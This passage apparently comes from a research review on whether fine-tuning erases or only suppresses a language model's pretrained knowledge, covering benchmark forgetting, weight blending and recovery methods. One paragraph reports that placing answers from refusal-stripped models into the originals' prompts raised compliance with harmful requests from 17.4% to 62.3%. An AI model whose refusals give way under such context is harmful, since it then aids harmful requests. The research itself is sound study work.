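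Token-shift tests can support the claim that the knowledge in an aligned model's answers came from pretraining. They are much weaker evidence that the aligned model retains all of the base model's knowledge, because a fact it has lost may never appear in its answers. Lake and colleagues' search for missing content partly addresses this problem, but only for open-ended questions and for facts that appeared in the base model's answers.

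### How deep the change goes

Experiments on models' internal states suggest that post-training is "superficial" in that it mainly changes how a model uses information it already has, but not in its effects, since it can make the model's answers better or worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models' own answers could not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training fixed several base models' answers. In both tasks, the internal states already held the needed information.

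This largely fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but some of the change occurred before the last steps leading to the output. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another and, for the authorship task, traced the change to weights in the early layers. Both tasks supply the text to be judged, so they provide little evidence about whether a model retains facts from pretraining.

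Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, come closer to measuring what post-training removes. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before post-training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The developers' original run, which used the same data without the insertions, served as the control. Among documents that were new to the model and inserted once, training on a document raised its log probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token relative to its partner. This effect is small, about 22 nats over a 1,000-token document.

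The team then put both models through the full official post-training, and 89% of the effect remained. Ordinary training had removed far more, since documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Post-training therefore preserved most of what the model had recently learned from particular documents, and the model could still use it on plain text without chat formatting. The measure covers a document's wording as well as its facts, so it does not show whether the model could still answer questions about the document.

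## Benchmark scores before and after post-training

Benchmarks directly test whether a post-trained model still answers questions correctly, but an average score can hide losses that are offset by gains. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers to each question before and after post-training. They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They count a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as a gain, which they call backward transfer.

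### Correcting the counts for guessing

Some answers change only because the model was guessing. The team assumes, as the formula for chance-corrected accuracy does, that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. A model with accuracy a then gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. If its accuracy after training is b, the team subtracts

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

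from both the share of answers lost and the share gained.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 150 answers going from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. About 67 of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. The model now gets 30% of questions wrong, so by the formula, about 20 of those guesses would turn wrong. Subtracting 20 from both counts leaves corrected forgetting of 130 questions, or 13 points, and a corrected gain of 30 questions, or 3 points. The net loss is still 10 points.

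This correction can be too small. For example, a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions might reliably answer 60% correctly and pick at random on the other 40%. If training changes nothing and the model picks afresh each time, it will be right before training and wrong afterwards on 0.40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of the questions. The formula removes only 3%, so the model would appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers and gained another 4.5%.

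Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which makes the error smaller. The final reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, but the model still showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 points of gains. Differences of a point or two in these results may therefore be noise, which could be larger in weaker models because they guess more often.

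### Losses and gains from instruction tuning

The table compares five general-purpose base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each cell gives corrected forgetting and then the corrected gain, in percentage points.

| Category | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 11.2 |
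| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
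| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
| Total | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

Harmon and colleagues call this forgetting low to moderate. Total gains slightly exceed total losses in all five pairs. Losses exceed gains in four Qwen2.5-Coder models, whose base versions had extra training on code. Their losses from instruction tuning ranged from 8.4 to 13.0 points, and their gains ranged from 7.4 to 9.3.

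Larger Qwen models forgot less overall. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 17% of what it could answer before tuning, compared with 9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the culture and knowledge categories, however, the three larger models lost more than the smallest one.

Those two category names are misleading, though. "Culture" has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" combines two sets of MMLU questions with an object-counting task and a reading test that supplies the text. The broader sets of factual questions are in the liberal arts category and the science and technology category, where the five models lost between 4.4 and 8.7 points. The team also grouped tasks partly because their scores changed in similar ways, which exaggerates the differences between categories.

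Mathematics scores rose by 16 to 19 points, but the test procedure may account for part of the gain. The base models received solved examples that showed the answer format. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics category, those examples contained no reasoning, while the tuned models reasoned step by step before answering. The team attributes much of the gain from instruction tuning to models making better use of what they already know. Models could also answer more questions correctly because they learned something new from the tuning data, and the scores do not separate the two explanations.

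Newly wrong answers are just as ambiguous. After heavy training on coding problems, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 17.7 points and gained 6.7. The team read such models' answers and found that some gave a number instead of the option's letter, while others put the answer inside Python code. A model that does this may still retain the fact, so at least part of the loss looks like suppression. But when a model clearly picks the wrong letter, the score alone can't show whether training erased the fact or only made it harder to retrieve.

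### Changes in behaviour and reliability

*CapTrack* uses 28 benchmarks to cover a wider range of abilities, which it sorts into three groups. CAN is what a model can do with a good prompt, including recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. WILL is what it does by default, such as how readily it refuses and how much it writes. HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by using tools correctly or still following an earlier instruction later in a conversation.

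In the study, researchers trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. All seven had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show how more tuning affects a finished assistant. The researchers compared further instruction tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. DPO measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model.

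The next table shows some effects of instruction tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family. The figures are percentages of the starting value, so a 10% fall from a score of 60 is 6 points.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
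| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Factual knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code. Multilingual performance fell by up to 29.4%, with Llama worst affected. These losses are easy to miss on an ordinary knowledge test. After one round of legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

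DPO lowered scores much less than instruction tuning did. Llama's reasoning score, for instance, fell by 1.2% with DPO and 8.2% with instruction tuning. The exceptions include performance across languages, which fell by about 9% with DPO, and refusal of unsafe requests, which fell by 7.1% in Llama. Applying DPO after instruction tuning reversed some of the earlier losses, reducing Llama's deficit in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%.

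In a further experiment, the team gave both methods the same amount and mix of data, the same learning rate and the same batch size. The average fall was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for instruction tuning, so the training objective seems to matter. DPO's comparison with a frozen model may keep the new model close to the old one. However, the experiment did not match how much the models learned, and a method that teaches a model less will usually disturb it less.

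Many of the largest changes are also hard to describe as lost ability. In one of the sharpest, the rate at which Gemma models tried to respond to long prompts with the final question cut off fell by 54.9% after post-training. Refusing such a prompt may be reasonable, and some users prefer shorter answers. *CapTrack* acknowledges this, and notes that models whose default behaviour changed a lot often kept their underlying skills. But its CAN scores also come from a limited set of prompts, so they could miss abilities that a different prompt would bring out.

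### How the test format affects the comparison

Whether a base model or its tuned version scores higher can depend on the prompt. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested such pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt included either no examples or eight worked solutions. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The table gives the percentage solved for four of the pairs.

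| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples, the three larger tuned models trailed their base versions by about 31 to 33 points. With examples, the tuned Qwen model slightly outscored its base version, and the other two came within four points of theirs. Examples raised the tuned Llama 3 70B's score by 33 points without any change to its weights, so tuning can't have erased the ability to solve the problems that account for those points.

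The comparison between base and tuned models is not entirely fair because the team tested them differently. For the base models, the team started each attempt with a different likely first token, which produced 20 distinct solutions, and used a small language model to extract the answers. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON. The team also sampled from them at a temperature of 0.05, so low that the 20 attempts were probably almost identical and amounted to little more than one real attempt at each problem. The low scores without examples may reflect this procedure as much as the effects of tuning.

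Base models can suffer from the test format too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper on written reasoning, the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 50% on GSM8K and 16% on MMLU without examples. Three worked examples raised these scores to 76% and 70%, compared with 86.5% and 74.8% for the tuned version. MMLU has four options, so a score of 16% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The base model was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. An evaluator who used only the prompt without examples would credit instruction tuning with a gain of 59 points on MMLU, although most of that knowledge was already there. (The base figures rest on only 50 questions per test.)

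The program that grades the answers can also affect the measured gap between a base model and its tuned version. On Math-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, Munjal and colleagues found that the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with one grader and 0.8 points below with another. Both graders used rules to check mathematical notation and sometimes rejected correct answers because of how the model had written them.

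### When style improves and exam scores fall

*The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) shows how different measures of the same training can give conflicting results. Zhang and Fan adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for teaching computer science in Chinese. They trained it on textbook-style questions and answers in several rounds, each building on an earlier one. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this is another study of later specialisation.

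The training improved the model's answers by the usual measures. Character overlap with reference answers rose from 0.292 to 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model judge preferred a later version to the first-round version in 87 of 126 decided comparisons. But on 1,359 multiple-choice exam questions, all six versions trained after the first round scored 2.4 to 3.8 points below the starting model. The version trained only on weak topics had the highest text overlap on questions about those topics and the lowest exam score.

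| Version | Exam accuracy (%) | Loss on the correct option | Probability on the letters A–D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.86 | 2.03 | 100.0 |
| First round | 68.65 | 0.86 | 90.0 |
| Trained on weak topics | 67.11 | 1.02 | 85.1 |
| Deployed version | 67.92 | 0.99 | 90.8 |
| Retrained from the start | 70.79 | 1.24 | 99.6 |

The loss column gives the average negative log probability of the correct option among the four. The loss roughly halved in the deployed version, even though that version answered fewer questions correctly. The starting model was so overconfident that its loss was worse than the 1.39 nats it would get from giving each option a probability of one quarter. Training reduced that overconfidence, which lowered the loss by more than the extra mistakes raised it.

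The tuned versions also gave less probability to the letters A to D, which suggests that they were drifting away from the exam's answer format. This drift doesn't directly explain the lower scores, because the test compared only the four letters with one another. The deployed version missed 135 questions that the starting model had answered correctly, and correctly answered 95 that the starting model had missed. In total, 230 results changed, for a net loss of 40 questions.

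Zhang and Fan avoided the forgetting when they retrained from the starting model with a larger adapter (the small set of added weights they trained), larger batches and more carefully checked data. This version matched the starting model's exam score. Because they changed several things at once, the result does not show which change mattered most. Another retrained version, without the checked data, also came within a point of the starting model, which suggests that the training settings prevented much of the forgetting.

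The judge preferred the retrained version 61 times and the deployed version 61 times, so it did not detect the improvement. The team had originally discarded the better model. With only 144 prompts, the comparison had about a 16% chance of detecting a true five-point preference. The two versions may also have written equally good textbook answers.

### Tuning on unfamiliar facts

The exam results don't show which part of the training caused the losses. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated one possible cause, training on facts the model doesn't know. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B questions such as "What is the capital of France?", using 20 different sets of example questions in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then tuned the model on 8,000 known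 and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

Accuracy on those held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the unknown facts. When the team tuned on known facts only, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. The harm in this experiment therefore came from learning new facts, not from learning to answer questions. Larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same trends.

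The team's main remedy is self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy as the teacher, and continued training on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ KL(teacher‖model)

The first term rewards the model for learning the new answers. The second penalises it for moving away from the teacher's predictions on the same examples, with both sets of predictions sharpened by a temperature of 0.5. With λ set to 1, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that changes in a model's predictions track forgetting better than changes in its weights do.

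A simpler remedy is to train only the attention layers. When this was done, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts, and held-out accuracy ended at 93.1%. Training only the feed-forward layers gave 78.2%, about the same as training the whole model. Freezing the feed-forward layers is useful when the new facts don't matter, such as when a developer wants to teach only a style of answering.

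The problem is smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Held-out factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy reached in any of the runs, but only about 2.5 points below the base model's 82.0%. Some of the forgetting measured from a peak is therefore the loss of an improvement that tuning had produced. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, above the base model, and the model answered open-ended requests as well as it did with standard tuning.

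New facts seem to damage a model's existing knowledge most when they resemble what it already knows. Some models learned which countries invented places were in, with names made by combining real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other models learned the same kind of fact about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points in the models trained on realistic names, but by at most 4 in those trained on identifiers. Both sets were the same size and the models learned both completely, so a lack of storage space can't explain the difference.

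In the team's explanation, a model stores a fact by linking an internal vector for its subject, k, to a vector for its answer, u. One training step on a new subject j with answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. The push is much weaker from a random identifier.

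The measurements only partly support this. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose steadily with similarity to real cities, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names. Under the theory, however, interference should also grow with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity. The identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them should have interfered far more than 10,000 realistic names, but they interfered less. Raw similarity must overstate how much the identifiers disturb real places, perhaps because much of that similarity is common to all names.

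The explanation also does not show whether the model loses the old fact. If Greece now outscores Italy as the answer for Milan, the model gives the wrong country but may still store the link to Italy. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of these errors may reflect impaired recall of facts the model still stores.

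## Attempts to recover what fine-tuning removed

Recovery experiments try to bring back a lost ability to test whether fine-tuning suppressed or erased it. If the ability returns and the procedure could not have taught it, the tuned model must still have stored it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of erasure, because another method might have worked.

When a fine-tuned model regains an ability, it is hard to rule out that the recovery method taught the ability anew. Some methods change only the prompt, while others train the model further, mix in the original model's weights, or have the original model write the answer.

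### Changing the prompt

In Munjal and colleagues' tests, worked examples in the prompt were enough to restore much of a tuned model's mathematics score, even though a prompt adds very little information. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt, which could explain such effects. The model would still have the ability but treat the request as a different task, closer to its tuning data.

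As calculated earlier, a changed guess about the source of a text adds only a few nats to the loss over a whole document. But a benchmark answer may be a single token, and a few nats can make that token much less likely. If the probability the model gives to the right reading of the task falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the probability of the correct answer can fall by a factor of up to 99, for example from 0.9 to about 0.01. Such a change could therefore explain a large drop in a benchmark score, but not much of the rise in pretraining loss.

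If the explanation is right, a prompt that looks like the tuning data should be a poor way to recover an ability. One result from Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fits this. They tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from 40,000 English descriptions. The same prompt, used in training and testing, told the models to explain their estimates in the language of the description. The models replied to non-English descriptions in the right language 77.3% of the time before tuning and 1.9% of the time afterwards. They probably had not lost the other languages altogether, and a prompt unlike the one used in training might have worked better.

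### Training on web text again

A second approach is to train the tuned model briefly on ordinary text. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried this in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on Alpaca for ten passes, then trained checkpoints from different points in the tuning for a single pass over web text, with about as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data. To avoid teaching anything new, they chose passages that Llama already predicted well and had probably seen in pretraining.

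Perplexity on held-out web text rose throughout the tuning, but extra training returned it to about the base model's level, however far it had risen. Early in tuning, most models scored below the base model on MMLU and ARC, and the extra training brought them level with it or above it. After about four passes of tuning for the smaller model and two for the larger one, accuracy stayed below the base model's even after the extra training. The team calls the early phase "pseudo forgetting" and the late phase "actual forgetting".

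In the late phase, perplexity recovered but scores did not, the reverse of what happened to Tibrewal and colleagues' memory model. A return to normal text prediction therefore doesn't show that a model has regained its knowledge.

The perplexity result is also less complete than it looks. The values are all between about 2.5 and 5, which suggests the test passages were unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues also compared the restored models with an untouched base model. Li and colleagues used a stricter test, in which aligned models failed to catch up with base models given the same further training.

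The early recovery is good evidence of suppression, since a small sample of familiar web pages is unlikely to supply the answers to exam questions. The late failure is weaker evidence of erasure, because every version received the same amount of extra training and the more heavily tuned ones may have needed more. The differences are also small. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores all fall between 41% and 47%.

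The team suggests that overconfidence and memorised instruction data cause the late phase. Both increased during tuning, but so would anything else that grows with the number of passes. The larger model's earlier decline seems to conflict with Bethune and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less. But they measured text prediction at the point where each model did best on the new data, while here both models trained for all ten passes at the same learning rate.

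### Moving the weights back towards the base model

When both versions of a model are available, anyone can blend their weights. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied the simplest blend, known as partial adaptation:

W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_tuned − W_base)

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1, and making it requires no training. The team tried nine values of λ on 18 released models and tested each blend on 21 datasets, with worked examples in the prompt. They also measured how often a judge preferred each blend's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0.

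The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the difference in win rate, in percentage points, between the best few-shot blend and the fully tuned model.

| Model | Base, few-shot | Tuned, few-shot | Best blend, few-shot | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.50 | −15.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 0.375 | −6.02 |
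| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.50 | −9.95 |

Full tuning was never the best setting for few-shot accuracy. Averaged over 18 models, the base versions scored 59.4, the tuned versions 59.1 and the best blends of the two 61.3. For 17 of the models, the best blend beat both the base and tuned versions, by up to 2.5 points. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because the team chose the best of nine blends using the same datasets on which it reports results.

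Instruction following fell by 0.93 to 16.64 points of win rate, but a smaller step back toward the base model often avoids most of that loss. At λ = 0.625, Llama 2 70B's few-shot score rose 5.9%, from 60.9 to about 64.5, while its win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms.

By a rough calculation, a blend halfway between the base model and the tuned model has three quarters of the full improvement in instruction loss and only a quarter of the full rise in pretraining loss. This assumes that pretraining loss is lowest at the base model, that instruction loss is lowest at the tuned model, and that both follow a parabola along the line between them. Under the same assumptions, a blend that is a fraction λ of the way to the tuned model has λ² of the rise in pretraining loss and 1 − (1 − λ)² of the improvement in instruction loss. Real losses may not follow parabolas over such a distance,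 and win rates may not follow the loss.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the same idea to a later stage of training. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then repeatedly trained it on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. They compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes and distillation from the earlier model. Averaging the weights from before and after the reward training gave the best trade-off between reward and test scores in almost every case. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when there was four times as much replayed text as reward-training data.

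The effect of averaging depended on the layer. When the team averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. The team therefore developed heterogeneous model averaging, which divides the layers into three groups and gives each its own mixing weight. A search finds the three weights that maximise the reward while keeping the mean of the weights fixed.

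On Zephyr-7B-β, a released model trained with DPO, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The gains are modest, and Lin and colleagues say some of the tax remains. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting.

Methods that blend the weights of the base and tuned models are useful for building better models, but they reveal little about which abilities the tuned model retains. Setting λ, the tuned model's share of the blend, to 0 restores every lost ability because the result is the base model. At λ = 0.25, three quarters of each weight still comes from the base model. A blend that outperforms both models shows that their strengths can be combined, but the lost ability could still have come from the base model's share.

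### Answering with the original model

SFT-as-Context (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) uses the original model more directly. The tuned model first answers the question. The original model then receives the question, that answer and a fixed set of instructions, and writes the final response. Under the instructions for mathematics and coding, it must return the answer unchanged unless it finds a concrete error or an unmet requirement. The method doesn't change either model's weights.

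Tang, Hua and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models. The originals had all been instruction-tuned already, and the tuned versions specialised in mathematics, coding or nutrition. One of the tests, MathIF, attaches format rules to mathematics problems, such as writing the whole answer in lowercase. The team measured recovery as

R = (s − s_worse) / (s_better − s_worse)

where s is the combined system's score and the other two are the scores of the better and worse of the two models. A value of 100% means that the combination matches the better model.

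| Test | Original (%) | Tuned (%) | Combined (%) | R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, correct answers | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 95.9 |
| MathIF, all format rules obeyed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 | 85.1 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 95.0 |
| Nutrition, reply in the right language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 | 95.2 |
| Nutrition, non-food input recognised | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 | 98.9 |

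The system does more than choose between the two models' answers. On MathIF, it got the answer right and obeyed every rule in 30.7% of cases, while picking the better of the two models' responses to each question with perfect hindsight would have achieved 27.2%. In one example, the tuned model solved a polynomial problem but broke the lowercase rule by calling the remainder R. The original model kept the solution and changed the letter.

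Two control experiments show that the recovered abilities came from the other model's answers. When the tuned nutrition models received their own answers as context, they replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time and recognised non-food inputs 17.9% of the time, slightly worse than before. When the original models received their own answers, they kept their general abilities, but their nutrition estimates were much less accurate than with the tuned models' answers. Their average error was 36.6 instead of 18.4 for English descriptions and 77.4 instead of 63.6 for non-English ones. A tuned model's answers can also help a model it wasn't trained from. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, made smaller errors in nutrition estimates when given answers from a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model than either model made alone.

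SFT-as-Context therefore works around forgetting without reversing it. The tuned model would give the same answer in the first step whether it had suppressed or completely lost its knowledge of format rules, and the original model would repair that answer in the same way.

A further experiment shows that context alone can hide an intact ability. The team took seven models that others had altered to stop refusing harmful requests, and put those models' answers in the prompts of the unaltered originals. This raised the originals' compliance with harmful requests in a standard test from 17.4% to 62.3%. Their weights were the same in both conditions, so the added context had suppressed most of their refusals without erasing anything. An evaluator who saw only the second figure might have concluded that the models had lost the ability to refuse.

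### Training a module to make repairs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the tuned model's weights frozen and attach a small network to it. This network reads some of the model's internal states and adds a correction just before the output layer:

h′ = h + g(x) · c

Here h is the tuned model's final internal state for a token, c is the correction, and g(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on the task the model was tuned for, to preserve the specialised skill. The network has about 10 million parameters, roughly 0.13% of the main model's size.

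Training a repair network for every tuned model would be slow, so the team trained a second network, the generator, to produce these networks. The generator's input is a "fingerprint" of the tuned model, which is the average change in internal states from the base model to the tuned one on 150 general prompts. The team then tested the generated repairs on models tuned for tasks the generator had never seen.

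The base models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across three unseen tasks, repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the tuned models' score on the tasks they were tuned for. Individual results varied widely, as the models tuned to classify contract clauses show.

| Test | Qwen base | Qwen tuned | Qwen repaired | Llama base | Llama tuned | Llama repaired |
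|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| MATH | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

On ARC-Challenge, the repaired Qwen model scored 14 points higher than the base model. The repair networks' training data can explain this gain, whereas the recovery of lost abilities can't. The networks learned from about 71,000 labelled examples covering all 15 benchmarks, including 889 for ARC-Challenge. The test questions were separate, but the networks could still learn what kind of answer scores well on each benchmark.

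Much of the repair also doesn't depend on which model is being repaired. When the team removed the fingerprint and used one repair network for every tuned Qwen model, the average score fell by only 2.24 points. Repair had raised that average by about 7 points, so roughly two thirds of the gain remained without information about what a particular model had lost. Attaching the same network to the base model would show how much of the gain comes from ordinary training on the benchmarks, but Tang, Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

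The MATH result is better evidence of suppression. The tuned Qwen model solved 3.6% of these competition problems, and the repaired one solved 39.4%, almost exactly the base model's score. A network of 10 million parameters is very unlikely to solve such problems by itself, even after training on several thousand of them. Most of the ability must still have been in the frozen model. Perhaps the small network only had to make it start a worked solution instead of a short label.

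Llama's MMLU score, corrected for chance, fell from 52% to 4% and did not recover. Two passes through 4,000 contract clauses are unlikely to have destroyed knowledge of dozens of subjects, and the same model regained most of its loss on ARC-Challenge. The model may instead have lost the ability to match answers with their letters, which MMLU questions usually require, and the repair network may have failed to restore it.

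### What a recovery proves

The strength of a recovery experiment depends on how likely the result would have been if the knowledge were gone:

P(recovery | knowledge stored) / P(recovery | knowledge erased)

Recovering an ability is good evidence that fine-tuning suppressed it if recovery would be much less likely had the ability been erased. With SFT-as-Context, recovery is about as likely either way, because the original model supplies the missing ability. Recovery from a prompt that contains no answers is very strong evidence of suppression, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long list of correct answers that it has no means of working out.

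The table ranks the methods from the least new information to the most.

| Method | What it adds | What a recovery shows about the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of the prompt | A few words | It still stores the ability |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A handful of solved problems | It still stores whatever the examples could not teach |
| Brief training on familiar web text | Many passages, few of them relevant to the test | It probably still stores the facts |
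| HyperRepair | About 10 million weights, shaped by labelled benchmark examples | It depends on whether so small a network could have learned the ability |
| Partial adaptation and model averaging | A share of every earlier weight | Very little |
| SFT-as-Context | The whole original model | Nothing |

The ranking applies to one ability at a time. Three worked examples are enough to teach a model to answer with a letter, so a prompt containing them can't show that the model retained that format through fine-tuning. It can show that the model retained its knowledge of chemistry, because three examples are too few to teach chemistry. HyperRepair likewise gives fairly strong evidence about competition mathematics and almost none about ARC-Challenge.

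The most direct way to check whether a procedure restores a lost ability or teaches it again is to apply the procedure to a model that never had the ability. If the ability appears there too, the procedure taught it. Such a model is hard to find for knowledge from the web, because nobody knows exactly what a base model has learned. Researchers can create one by using invented facts, and work on "spurious forgetting" has used synthetic data of this kind to distinguish lost knowledge from lost access to it.

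## Experiments on artificial grammars and invented facts

Some researchers write the training data themselves so they know exactly what a model has learned. They invent a grammar, or people whose birthplaces appear nowhere else, and can then look for those rules or facts in the model's answers and internal states.

### Invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) generated biographies with six attributes per person, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They chose the attributes at random, so one person's biography can't be used to predict another's. A transformer trained from scratch learned 100,000 of these biographies and then learned to answer questions about people from that group. Finally, it learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

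Within the first 150 updates on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the team took versions saved during this training, trained each for one pass on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half stayed near 100% for versions from the first 150 updates and was still 96% for the last version. The extra training did not include the people in the test, so the model could not have learned their birthdays from it.

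Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. Performance on a task falls, but training on data that shares no facts with that task restores it. They propose that the model keeps the facts but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply them to the task. The recovery training covered tens of thousands of people, so the result doesn't show how little training would have been enough.

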